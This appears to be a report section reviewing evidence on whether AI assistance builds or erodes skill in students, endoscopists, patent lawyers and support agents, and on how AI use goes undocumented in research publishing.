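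Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. That gain of 0.28 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations on the test and 0.24 on essay quality. These later results are less certain, since chance alone would produce gaps that large seven or eight times in a hundred.

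Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller gain on that test is the better evidence.

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things. A week later, their test scores were still 0.24 standard deviations above the control group's. Only 9%, about six students, had it do the work for them. Graders rated these students' essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the advantage was gone when they wrote unaided the following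 week. Six students are too few to support a firm conclusion, though the pattern matches the one among the developers who learned Trio.

This result is less unusual than the experiments that found harm might suggest. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other randomised experiments that gave students AI and then tested them without it, and the average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those experiments used systems that teachers or researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average is a better guide to AI tutors than to general assistants such as Copilot. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics students learned more from an AI tutor, in less time, than from an active-learning class.

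*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to office work. The participants, 1,174 adults in Argentina, received an email from an imaginary boss about a business in trouble, with a report containing text, a chart and a table, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and their replies were much better, by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more. Everyone then had to state the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions without the assistant.

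Former AI users did no worse than the control group. Those with less education scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, and those with more education scored 0.07 higher, which could be chance. So people who used the assistant had retained something from the task. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so a person could do well by remembering the assistant's diagnosis. Cruces and colleagues say they did not set out to test skill in general.

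They also grouped the people with access to the assistant by how much help they asked for and how long they worked. Among those who asked for a lot of help, the slower and faster workers sent equally good replies, so a manager reading only the replies could not have told them apart. But on the questions afterwards, the slower workers scored 0.73 standard deviations above people who used little help and little time, and the faster ones only 0.07 above.

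### Why the results differ

Most of these teams gave the same explanation, that people learn when they use an assistant to understand a task but not when they use it to avoid the task. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, participants chose how to use the assistant, which weakens the evidence. Keen students may be more likely to ask for explanations, and their keenness could also be why they learn more.

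Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem, and Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, including the Turkish one, learners steered towards doing their own thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, students given written advice pasted fewer questions into the assistant but did not score higher on their exams. So how people use an assistant does seem to affect how much they learn, but changing it does not always help.

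In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help with logic puzzles. They had 124 people use clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to some, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object. Some participants could buy help at a low price, others had to give up more of their bonus for it, and a control group could not buy it.

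In the final round, all three groups were equally accurate, but those who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the control group and 87 for those who had received expensive help. Wu and colleagues found that the number of requests did not predict improvement, but the share of time people had spent thinking before they asked did. The effect was modest, and they note that it is a correlation. It suggests that an organisation learns little about its staff's skill by counting how often they use an assistant.

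Understanding cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 25 developers who used the assistant to learn Trio, 21 asked it to explain something, yet the group still did worse on average than developers who had no assistant. Time may be part of the reason. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish as fast as they could, while the Middlebury students had 35 minutes and little else to do in that time. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary school pupils in which AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as those without it scored the same.

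The studies also rewarded participants differently. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whatever they solved and told them so, and the developers received a flat fee. The students at Middlebury earned a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and the adults in Argentina could earn gift cards for good work. People who can gain from doing well on the test have a reason to learn while they have the assistant. Research organisations reward finished reports through deadlines and publications, so they are more like the experiments that found a loss. The link between rewards and skill loss is a guess, because no experiment has varied the reward while holding the rest constant.

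The tests also measured different things. In Argentina and at Middlebury, people mainly had to know and explain a subject. Those who learned Trio, practised mathematics or solved fractions had to work through new problems themselves, and most of their results were worse. An assistant may be better at passing on knowledge than at building the ability to do something.

### Whether people notice

The experiments offer little support for the idea that using AI distorts people's judgement of themselves. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the later test. Those who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. The actual effect was 3.9 points, so the students who had been allowed to use AI guessed more accurately. The developers learning Trio also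 seem to have noticed their loss, since those with the assistant reported learning less than the others did.

Outside observers can make this error more easily. When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle round of puzzles to predict their final unaided performance, the prediction was too high for people who had bought help and too low for those who had not. A supervisor who judges a doctoral student by papers written with an assistant may make the same mistake, though the student may have a more accurate view of their own skill.

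### What a test minutes later cannot show

The adults whom Liu and colleagues tested had learned fractions at school and would not forget them in ten minutes, so the AI group's lower scores cannot be deskilling. The control group had just warmed up by solving a series of problems alone and seeing the correct solution after each mistake, while the AI group had not. The AI group had also lost access to the AI without warning, and some people may have stopped trying. Riva and colleagues similarly caution about motivation and adjustment. An hour of ordinary work might remove the whole difference, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how long it lasts.

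In the other experiments, people were mostly learning something new, such as a library, a topic in mathematics or the basics of gene editing. The results are therefore evidence about never-skilling, and apply more to the doctoral student than to the experienced statistician. They give a rough idea of the model's g over one sitting. For the developers who handed everything over, g was well below 1. The Middlebury students learned more in an assisted session than in an unaided one, so their g was above 1. None of the experiments gives any idea of d, the rate at which an established skill fades.

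A gain measured minutes later can also shrink. At Middlebury, the AI group's lead on the test fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9 within a week, though a fall of that size could be chance. Small losses might add up over years of daily use, as Liu and colleagues fear, but people might also learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Studies of patent lawyers, customer-support staff and doctors who perform colonoscopies are better evidence of long-term effects, because they cover months of real work.

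### When many people stop learning at once

A loss of skill may also affect people who never use the assistant. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of how this could happen. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and that each makes the other more valuable. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, gives the example of an investor who needs to understand shares, bonds and the state of the economy, as well as her own income and how much risk she can bear.

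The second assumption is that people learn both things through the same effort. When the investor works out what to do with her own money, she also adds a little to what everybody knows about investing. An AI agent that gives her accurate personal advice removes much of her reason to make that effort. She makes better decisions, and nobody notices that her contribution is missing. If most people rely on such advice, shared knowledge shrinks.

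Scientists at a research institute who share an electron microscope might each discover some of its quirks and mention them over lunch. If an AI assistant solves each person's problem in private, the next user may never hear about the quirks.

In the model, shared knowledge collapses only if people readily cut their effort when advice improves and the advice is accurate enough. It then eventually vanishes, even though everyone receives excellent personal advice. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that welfare can fall as AI becomes more accurate, so the best level of accuracy for society may be below the highest possible. Better ways of pooling what people know always help, and make a collapse less likely.

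Riva and colleagues call this a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organisation. The closest thing to evidence is a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites this decline in an appraisal of the model. The decline shows that programmers share less in public, but they may know as much as before and have stopped asking questions that the site had already answered many times.

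An objection in the same appraisal is that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. This assumption is hard to defend for research, because scientists publish results they obtained with AI, and those results add to shared knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model also assumes everyone in a generation is identical, generations do not overlap, and nobody values learning more than anyone else. Research organisations mix young and old and tend to hire people who like finding things out, so they should be more resistant to collapse than the population in the model.

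Whether shared knowledge would collapse depends above all on how readily people cut their effort, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured this. In a laboratory study at Middlebury, students with AI worked as long as those without, but they had a fixed amount of time. A scientist who saves an afternoon can choose whether to spend it reading about the method or starting the next paper.

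## Skill among working professionals after months of AI use

Few researchers have followed trained people through months of work with AI and then measured what they could do without it. The main evidence comes from two studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies, an experiment with patent lawyers, and the rollout of an AI assistant to customer-support agents. None of these people were scientists, so the results apply to research staff only as far as their work is similar.

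### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a small camera through a patient's large intestine to look for polyps, growths on its wall. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to get bowel cancer later, so hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. The AI systems in these studies draw a box around anything in the camera's picture that looks like a polyp. They are image-recognition programs rather than language models, and they take over only the spotting. Still, colonoscopy suits research on skill because each doctor repeats the same task hundreds of times and the results are counted.

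Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of those done before and 22.4% of those done after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The interval excludes 1, which would mean no change, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

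Scientific American presents the Polish study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". That is possible, but the study did not randomise the endoscopists, and other things changed when the centres introduced AI. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before and 1,382 in the three months after, so the doctors may have been more rushed or more tired. In the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, below their earlier rate without it. AI usually raises detection. In a randomised trial cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A low rate even with AI suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time, although a large loss of skill could also produce it. Sánchez classes before-and-after evidence as a "signal",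 meaning that it suggests a hypothesis and needs further testing.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Norwegian trial, which followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Six of the endoscopists had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues expected the AI to improve detection and the improvement to last after its removal.

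The table compares colonoscopies without AI, before and after the endoscopists had used it.

| Endoscopists | What counts as a find | Before AI | After AI came into use (Poland) or after its removal (Norway) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
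| Norway, 7 less experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. The two studies contradict each other less than this suggests, because their intervals for the odds ratio among experienced endoscopists overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A true odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from about 28% to 24%, fits both sets of data. The Norwegian trial is fairly good evidence against a loss as large as the one in the Polish study, but weak evidence against a smaller loss.

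The studies also differed in what they counted. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, which a laboratory has to confirm, while the Norwegian study counted only polyps that the endoscopist estimated to be at least 5 mm. In the randomised trial that Sánchez cites, much of the AI's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, so if doctors had stopped looking carefully for tiny growths, the Norwegian figures would not have shown it. But tiny polyps rarely become cancer, so missing only those would matter less to patients.

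### Individuals moved in opposite directions

Pedersen and colleagues also published each endoscopist's results. The letters identifying the endoscopists were added for this report, and the number of colonoscopies is in brackets.

| Endoscopist | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced A | 36.1% (216) | 34.3% (213) | 28.5% (260) |
| Experienced B | 37.3% (83) | 35.0% (103) | 38.3% (107) |
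| Experienced C | 11.6% (95) | 13.0% (100) | 9.4% (117) |
| Experienced D | 28.6% (325) | 20.5% (312) | 25.1% (255) |
| Experienced E | 14.3% (91) | 22.0% (100) | 27.7% (47) |
| Experienced F | 29.4% (265) | 31.9% (260) | 31.3% (259) |
| Less experienced G | 22.9% (96) | 28.0% (100) | 17.6% (17) |
| Less experienced H | 46.2% (104) | 49.5% (107) | 37.2% (94) |
| Less experienced I | 35.8% (106) | 47.5% (101) | 44.6% (112) |
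| Less experienced J | 22.0% (91) | 23.2% (69) | 12.0% (25) |
| Less experienced K | 30.6% (98) | 32.6% (92) | 30.5% (82) |
| Less experienced L | 36.6% (71) | 47.0% (100) | 40.2% (132) |
| Less experienced M | 28.6% (112) | 42.7% (82) | 28.6% (14) |

Endoscopist A's rate fell by almost eight percentage points, while E's nearly doubled. Pedersen and colleagues count six people who got worse between the first phase and the last, five who got better and two who stayed the same. The numbers are too small to show that AI harms some doctors and helps others, and none of the 13 changes is clearly real. For an endoscopist with 100 colonoscopies in each phase, a rate of around 30% has to move by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

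The less experienced group is more informative because its members' results all changed in the same direction. All seven found more polyps with AI than before, and fewer once it was gone. The group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and the adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) makes chance an unlikely explanation. They kept little or none of this improvement when working without AI.

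The group's final rate of 36.3% is only 0.5 percentage points above the 35.8% it would have reached if every member had kept exactly the same rate as before the AI. Even with no individual change, the group's rate would have risen because the better detectors did a larger share of the colonoscopies. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase. The odds ratio, which is adjusted for who did each colonoscopy, is therefore only 1.03, although the unadjusted rate suggests that the group kept about half of the gain.

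The trial is less useful on never-skilling. The less experienced endoscopists did their final colonoscopies on average about 17 months after their first, and doctors early in their careers would normally be expected to improve over that time. Their flat results could mean that they had already learned most of what practice teaches, or that the AI had slowed their learning. A comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI would have helped to separate these explanations. The mix of patients also changed, with more coming because of symptoms in the last phase.

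Experienced endoscopists got no measurable benefit from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to rely on it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who largely ignore an AI can hardly lose skill by using it, so this group's steady results offer only modest reassurance about people who do rely on one.

### Lost skill or a changed habit

The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when Budzyń and colleagues measured their results without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. Doctors who are used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may search the image less widely,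 even when the AI is off.

The speed of the Polish decline fits this explanation better than forgetting. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Under the earlier model of fading skill, their detection rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% within three months only if they lost about 16% of their skill a month, even assuming that colonoscopies with AI taught them nothing. That is fast for experts, although a detection rate is only a rough measure of skill. How carefully they looked could change much faster.

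The difference between a lost skill and a lazy habit matters to a research organisation because habits may be easier to reverse, though it makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma goes unnoticed. But the organisation will probably keep the assistant, so its staff will resemble the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones in the last phase. A scientist who reads most manuscripts with an assistant's comments beside the text might read the occasional one without comments less carefully, regardless of how well they could read after a month without the assistant.

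A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that endoscopists' detection rates without AI did not decline over three years after a hospital introduced it. Endoscopists who already detected many adenomas improved faster, while those who detected few did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. Still, the pattern matches what happened among patent lawyers.

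### Patent lawyers

A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. Lawyers learn over years to avoid wording that can narrow this protection unnecessarily, such as "must" and "essential", which the trade calls "patent profanity". Drafting a patent application is closer to research than colonoscopy is, because a lawyer has to understand a technical idea from an inventor's notes and describe it precisely.

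*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the MIT economist David Autor and six Google employees ran with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. They randomly gave 90 of the lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, while the other 43 kept their usual legal software. The tool could rewrite or insert sentences, comment on a draft as an editor or expert would, and look for inconsistencies. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention, and only those with the tool could use AI. At the end, everyone also corrected an error-filled patent draft without AI. 박 (2026) describes these tasks in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

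This last task, which lawyers call redlining, is a withdrawal test with a control group. Patent attorneys from another firm graded all the work without knowing who had used AI, with two scoring each piece for enforceability, accuracy, strategic ambiguity (how broadly and flexibly the lawyer had worded the claims), completeness and clarity.

The lawyers' drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better with AI after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90, and juniors (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors. On the redlining task, lawyers who had used AI for three months scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. Seniors accounted for this advantage. Those who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations above those who had not, which would move a senior from the middle of the group to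 about the 67th percentile. Juniors showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes more strong scores and more weak scores among them.

Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He thinks only lawyers who already had a good mental model of the work could use the AI to improve their skill. A junior and a senior may see the same suggestion, but the senior can tell why it is good or bad and learns from judging it. This explanation is attractive and also fits the Japanese endoscopists whom Okumura followed.

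The evidence for a difference between juniors and seniors is thin. Only 24 juniors completed the redlining task, 17 who had used AI and 7 who had not. By a simple calculation that ignores any statistical adjustments, a comparison this small would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the experiment reliably detecting it. By the same rough calculation, the gap between juniors and seniors could also be due to chance.

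The control group was small partly by design. Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), the trial's public registration, allowed for up to 350 participants. It gives recruitment limits and Google's goals for attracting users to the product as the reasons for making the AI group twice the size of the control group. Nordqvist's *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (2026) reports that 91 of the 133 lawyers who started completed everything. Each group lost about a third of its members, so dropout probably did not favour either one much.

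It is also unclear what the redlining task measured. An AI had written the faulty draft, and lawyers who had spent three months reading AI-written text may have become good at finding the kinds of mistakes AI makes, which could explain some of their advantage. That skill would still be useful to a scientist checking an assistant's work, but it is narrower than general legal judgement. Using a drafting tool also involves reviewing drafts, so the seniors had been practising something close to the test.

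The tool took over writing, and the AI group still had AI in the final drafting task, so nobody tested whether these lawyers could draft a patent as well without it. The experiment does provide good evidence that three months of AI use did not harm experienced lawyers' ability to review a document. The registered plan included reviewing tasks in both rounds, but 박 lists only one, at the end. Without an earlier score, nobody can tell which low-scoring juniors had declined and which had been weak from the start.

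Google ran and paid for the experiment, developed the tool and gives patent work to the firms that took part. A company that sells AI has more interest in finding that drafts improved than in finding that juniors learned nothing. As Nordqvist points out, three months cannot show what happens over a career.

### Customer-support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found a more favourable result in simpler work. In *Generative AI at Work*, they studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, change or ignore. It was trained on earlier chats, including those of the best agents. Agents resolved more problems per hour with it. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly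 improved at all.

The software occasionally failed unexpectedly, and the agents had to answer without suggestions. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant kept part of their gains, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions how good agents handle problems.

This is the best evidence that people can learn on the job from a tool that gives them answers, because it comes from real work and from people who had no reason to prepare for a test. But the work suits that kind of learning, since customers raise the same problems repeatedly and an agent who has seen a good reply ten times can type it from memory. The finding provides little evidence about tasks that differ each time. The outages also show only whether agents remembered recent suggestions after a short interruption. They cannot show whether a year of working without the tool would have made the agents better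 at solving new problems.

Both the support agents and the Norwegian endoscopists included less experienced people who did better with AI, but the agents kept some of their gains and the endoscopists did not. This may be because a suggested reply contains reasoning, or at least wording, that an agent can use next time, while a box around a polyp only marks a place on one patient's intestine and doesn't show why the doctor missed it. The studies differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

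### Pilots and the autopilot

Aviation has a much longer record, because airline pilots have worked with advanced automation for decades and regularly have to prove their skills in a simulator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even though many seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice mattered more for precise manual flying than total experience. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did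 worse than short-haul pilots. These studies compared pilots at one point in time, so differences between the pilots themselves may explain some of the results. Still, they suggest that people can keep a skill after losing the habit of thinking ahead that makes it useful. Similarly, a scientist might still be able to write analysis code but no longer notice when a result is implausible.

### How far the findings apply to research staff

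None of this evidence tests working scientists after AI is withdrawn, so the case that long-term use will weaken their skills rests on argument. For example, *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that senior scientists will still need deep expertise and warns that AI may remove the "productive struggle" through which younger ones acquire it. The patent experiment is compatible with this warning but too small to confirm it, and the Norwegian trial had no comparison group of learners without AI.

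Which of these groups offers the best comparison depends on the job. An administrator who answers recurring questions about travel rules or contracts does work much like customer support, and could plausibly learn good answers from an assistant and remember them. A biologist who inspects microscope images with software that marks suspicious cells is in a similar position to the endoscopists, and may search unmarked images less carefully. The senior patent lawyers are the best available comparison for an experienced scientist who drafts papers with an assistant and reviews other people's. Their results suggest that three months of AI use does not harm reviewing and may improve it.

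The evidence is weakest for doctoral students. The best comparison is with the 17 junior lawyers who used AI, but they were already qualified and had some professional experience. A doctoral student may be learning statistics, programming and scientific writing at the same time, and could use an assistant for all three from the first week.

The people in these studies also still did much of the work themselves. Endoscopists moved the camera, judged polyps and removed them, and support agents read every message and decided what to send. Like the short experiments, these studies may therefore understate how much practice a scientist loses by delegating a whole analysis.

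Scientists have some protection against skill loss that the endoscopists lacked. They can choose which tasks to do by hand, while the Polish centres decided which colonoscopies would use AI. They also discuss their work with colleagues and reviewers, who may ask why a method was right for the data. A doctor who misses an adenoma is normally not questioned about it, because nobody noticed it.

But the Polish decline was discovered only because the hospitals had counted adenomas in every colonoscopy, before and after the AI arrived. If a scientist became slightly worse at spotting a flawed analysis, the figures their institute already collects would probably not change.

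## How AI use goes unrecorded in research work

The Polish hospitals also knew which colonoscopies doctors had done with AI. Few research organisations could sort their reports and papers by whether staff had used AI, because staff paste, edit and forward AI output as part of ordinary work, and most traces of it disappear.

### From a prompt to a published paper

Suppose a sociologist at a public institute has asked 1,200 farmers to explain in writing why they gave up a drought-resistant seed. She pastes their answers into an AI assistant and asks it to sort them by reason and count each group. Her chat history will show this request but not the instructions that the vendor adds to every conversation, and it may not show which version of the model replied.

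The assistant's first table puts 24% of the answers under cost and a fifth under "other". She rewords the request twice, and the third table looks tidier, with 31% under cost. It doesn't mark the answers that could have gone into two groups.

She then checks 50 answers against the table, corrects a few, and writes a paragraph that mixes her own sentences with the assistant's. The document contains the final number but not the two earlier tables, the size of her check or the corrections. For an internal report, a colleague reduces the paragraph to the claim that cost is the main reason farmers give up the seed. The report leaves out the percentage and the name of the person who could explain it.

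A year later the result appears in a journal. In the methods section, the sociologist writes that the team sorted the answers into six groups. At the end of the paper, she states that she used ChatGPT to improve the language. Both statements are true, but most readers will assume that people did the sorting. If another team sorts the same answers by hand and gets 24%, that team cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model, the third wording of the request or the sociologist's corrections.

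### Three kinds of opacity

Three things keep the other team from finding out how the answers were sorted. First, the model is opaque, because nobody outside the vendor can examine what it learned from, and even the vendor cannot fully explain why it put a particular answer under "cost". The vendor can also change the model without asking anyone, as Microsoft did with Copilot between Fraunhofer's two surveys. Second, nobody logged what the assistant did and what the sociologist did. Third, the use is undeclared, so readers never learn that an assistant sorted the answers.

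Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others. An honest declaration would not let anyone rerun a model that the vendor has replaced, and a complete log would not help readers if it stayed on the sociologist's laptop. *Disclosure is not documentation* (Cwik, 2026) distinguishes between telling readers that researchers used AI, which is disclosure, and recording how they used it, which is documentation. Documentation includes the task, the model, the prompts, the material entered, the output kept and the checks made. Journals often treat the two as the same thing. The sociologist made only a limited disclosure and kept no documentation.

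### What changes as use becomes routine

Vendors eventually withdraw old models, and once the version that sorted the farmers' answers is gone, nobody can rerun the sociologist's analysis. The longer an institute relies on an assistant, the more of its past results rest on models that no longer exist, and a new version may also bias results differently. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, adds that vendors decide who may use their models and at what price. He wants independent science to move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, but concedes that they are expensive to run and weaker than the best commercial ones. An institute that kept a copy of an open-weight model could repeat a 2026 analysis in 2031.

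The division of work becomes harder to reconstruct when people leave. Whoever inherits the seed project will find a spreadsheet with six groups but not the chat, which was in the sociologist's account. Organisations may also choose not to keep the text of chats, as Argonne did.

If the sociologist had asked an agent to write a program that sorts the answers by fixed rules, the program would remain, and anyone could run it. Agents also produce a record of their steps. An institute that archived both would have better documentation than it usually gets from a person working by hand in a spreadsheet.

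People may stop declaring AI use when it no longer seems remarkable. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers that named the normalisation of AI as a possible reason for not disclosing its use. In *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, a survey of researchers in that field, 75 of the 110 who used generative AI had not disclosed it. Of those 75, 60% thought their use too minor to mention and 56% did not think disclosure necessary. Neither reason involves weak skills, which suggests that poor transparency can arise without deskilling.

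### What researchers notice while they work

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers use AI tools to explore literature and develop research ideas. The participants thought aloud during sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, which can capture doubts that people forget before they fill in a questionnaire. They used an assistant of their choice and two specialised tools, Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which summarises papers with a language model.

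Seven of the 15 participants treated invented content as a failure of transparency as well as accuracy. Tools sometimes attached a correct claim to the wrong source, or to none. They also sometimes mixed false details with genuine citations, and participants could separate them only by checking everything. Readers can easily correct a wrong answer if it shows its source, but they have no starting point for checking a fluent answer without a traceable source.

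Nine participants complained that they could not see how the tools found or selected papers. One, who worked in library science, did not know how many databases a tool had searched and so could not properly report the sources of a literature review. Even a conscientious author cannot fill this gap, because it arises before writing begins.

Two of the 15 participants worried about what platforms do with unpublished ideas. One feared that a company might train its models on his prompts and leak his research question. This worry conflicts with documenting AI use, since a full log of prompts also records a scientist's unpublished ideas. In an earlier interview study, *Not a Swiss Army Knife*, Razi, Bouzoubaa and colleagues (2024) found that 12 of 18 academics raised concerns about personal data in spring 2023. The drop might mean that people have got used to the risk, but the two teams asked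 different questions.

All 15 participants in Gautam and Choi's study relied partly on signs such as a familiar author's name to decide what to believe, and eight repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand. Most of the doctoral students in the group had learned to do research before AI tools were common. The participants feared that newcomers would not notice the gaps, but the study included too few newcomers to test this.

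### Detected use and declared use

To measure undeclared use, researchers have to count the papers that declare AI use and estimate how many had AI help. Estimating is harder, because nobody can prove from a finished sentence whether a model helped write it.

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal". Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted 38 such words in 207,111 astronomy papers. They used papers from before 2020 to measure how often astronomers use these words unaided, and 392 papers with a declaration of AI use to measure how often the words appear in assisted text. They then calculated which mixture of the two would produce the counts in each quarter. This method gives a share for the whole field but can't show whether any particular paper was assisted.

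Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 showed signs of language model use, with a 95% interval of 46% to 62%, but only 0.81% declared it. The estimate depends on how often astronomers would now use the words treated as markers if language models did not exist, which nobody can observe. For the 54% figure, Saad and Ting assumed that a slow rise in these words from before 2020 had continued. This was the most cautious of their three assumptions, and the least cautious gave about 80%. No variant they tried gave less than 36%.

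The count of declarations is also uncertain. Saad and Ting searched 150 papers without a recorded declaration and found none they had missed, so they are unlikely to have overlooked declarations in more than 2% of papers. But 2% is more than twice the share of papers in which they counted a declaration. If they did miss that many, there would be about 19 papers with a trace for each declaration instead of 66, which is still a large gap.

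The highest estimate comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), which found signs of AI in 89% of biomedical papers by December 2025. It measured how many papers contained at least one word from a list and compared this with the trend from 2018 to 2022. Saad and Ting tried this kind of calculation on astronomy papers with neutral words such as "galaxy" and "temperature". The result should have been zero, but they got 51%, because papers have become longer and any given word is more likely to appear in them. The 89% may therefore be too high. But Holzwarth and colleagues also examined extracts of exactly 255 words, where length cannot matter, and found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

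He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5.2 million papers in 5,114 leading journals and searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Of these 75,172, 76 declared AI help with writing. He and Bu counted only declarations in the methods or acknowledgements sections, so they may have missed some elsewhere. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which searched everything but the reference list, found declarations in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, up from 1.1% in 2024. These declarations were concentrated at one publisher, and Elsevier asks its authors for a separate AI declaration.

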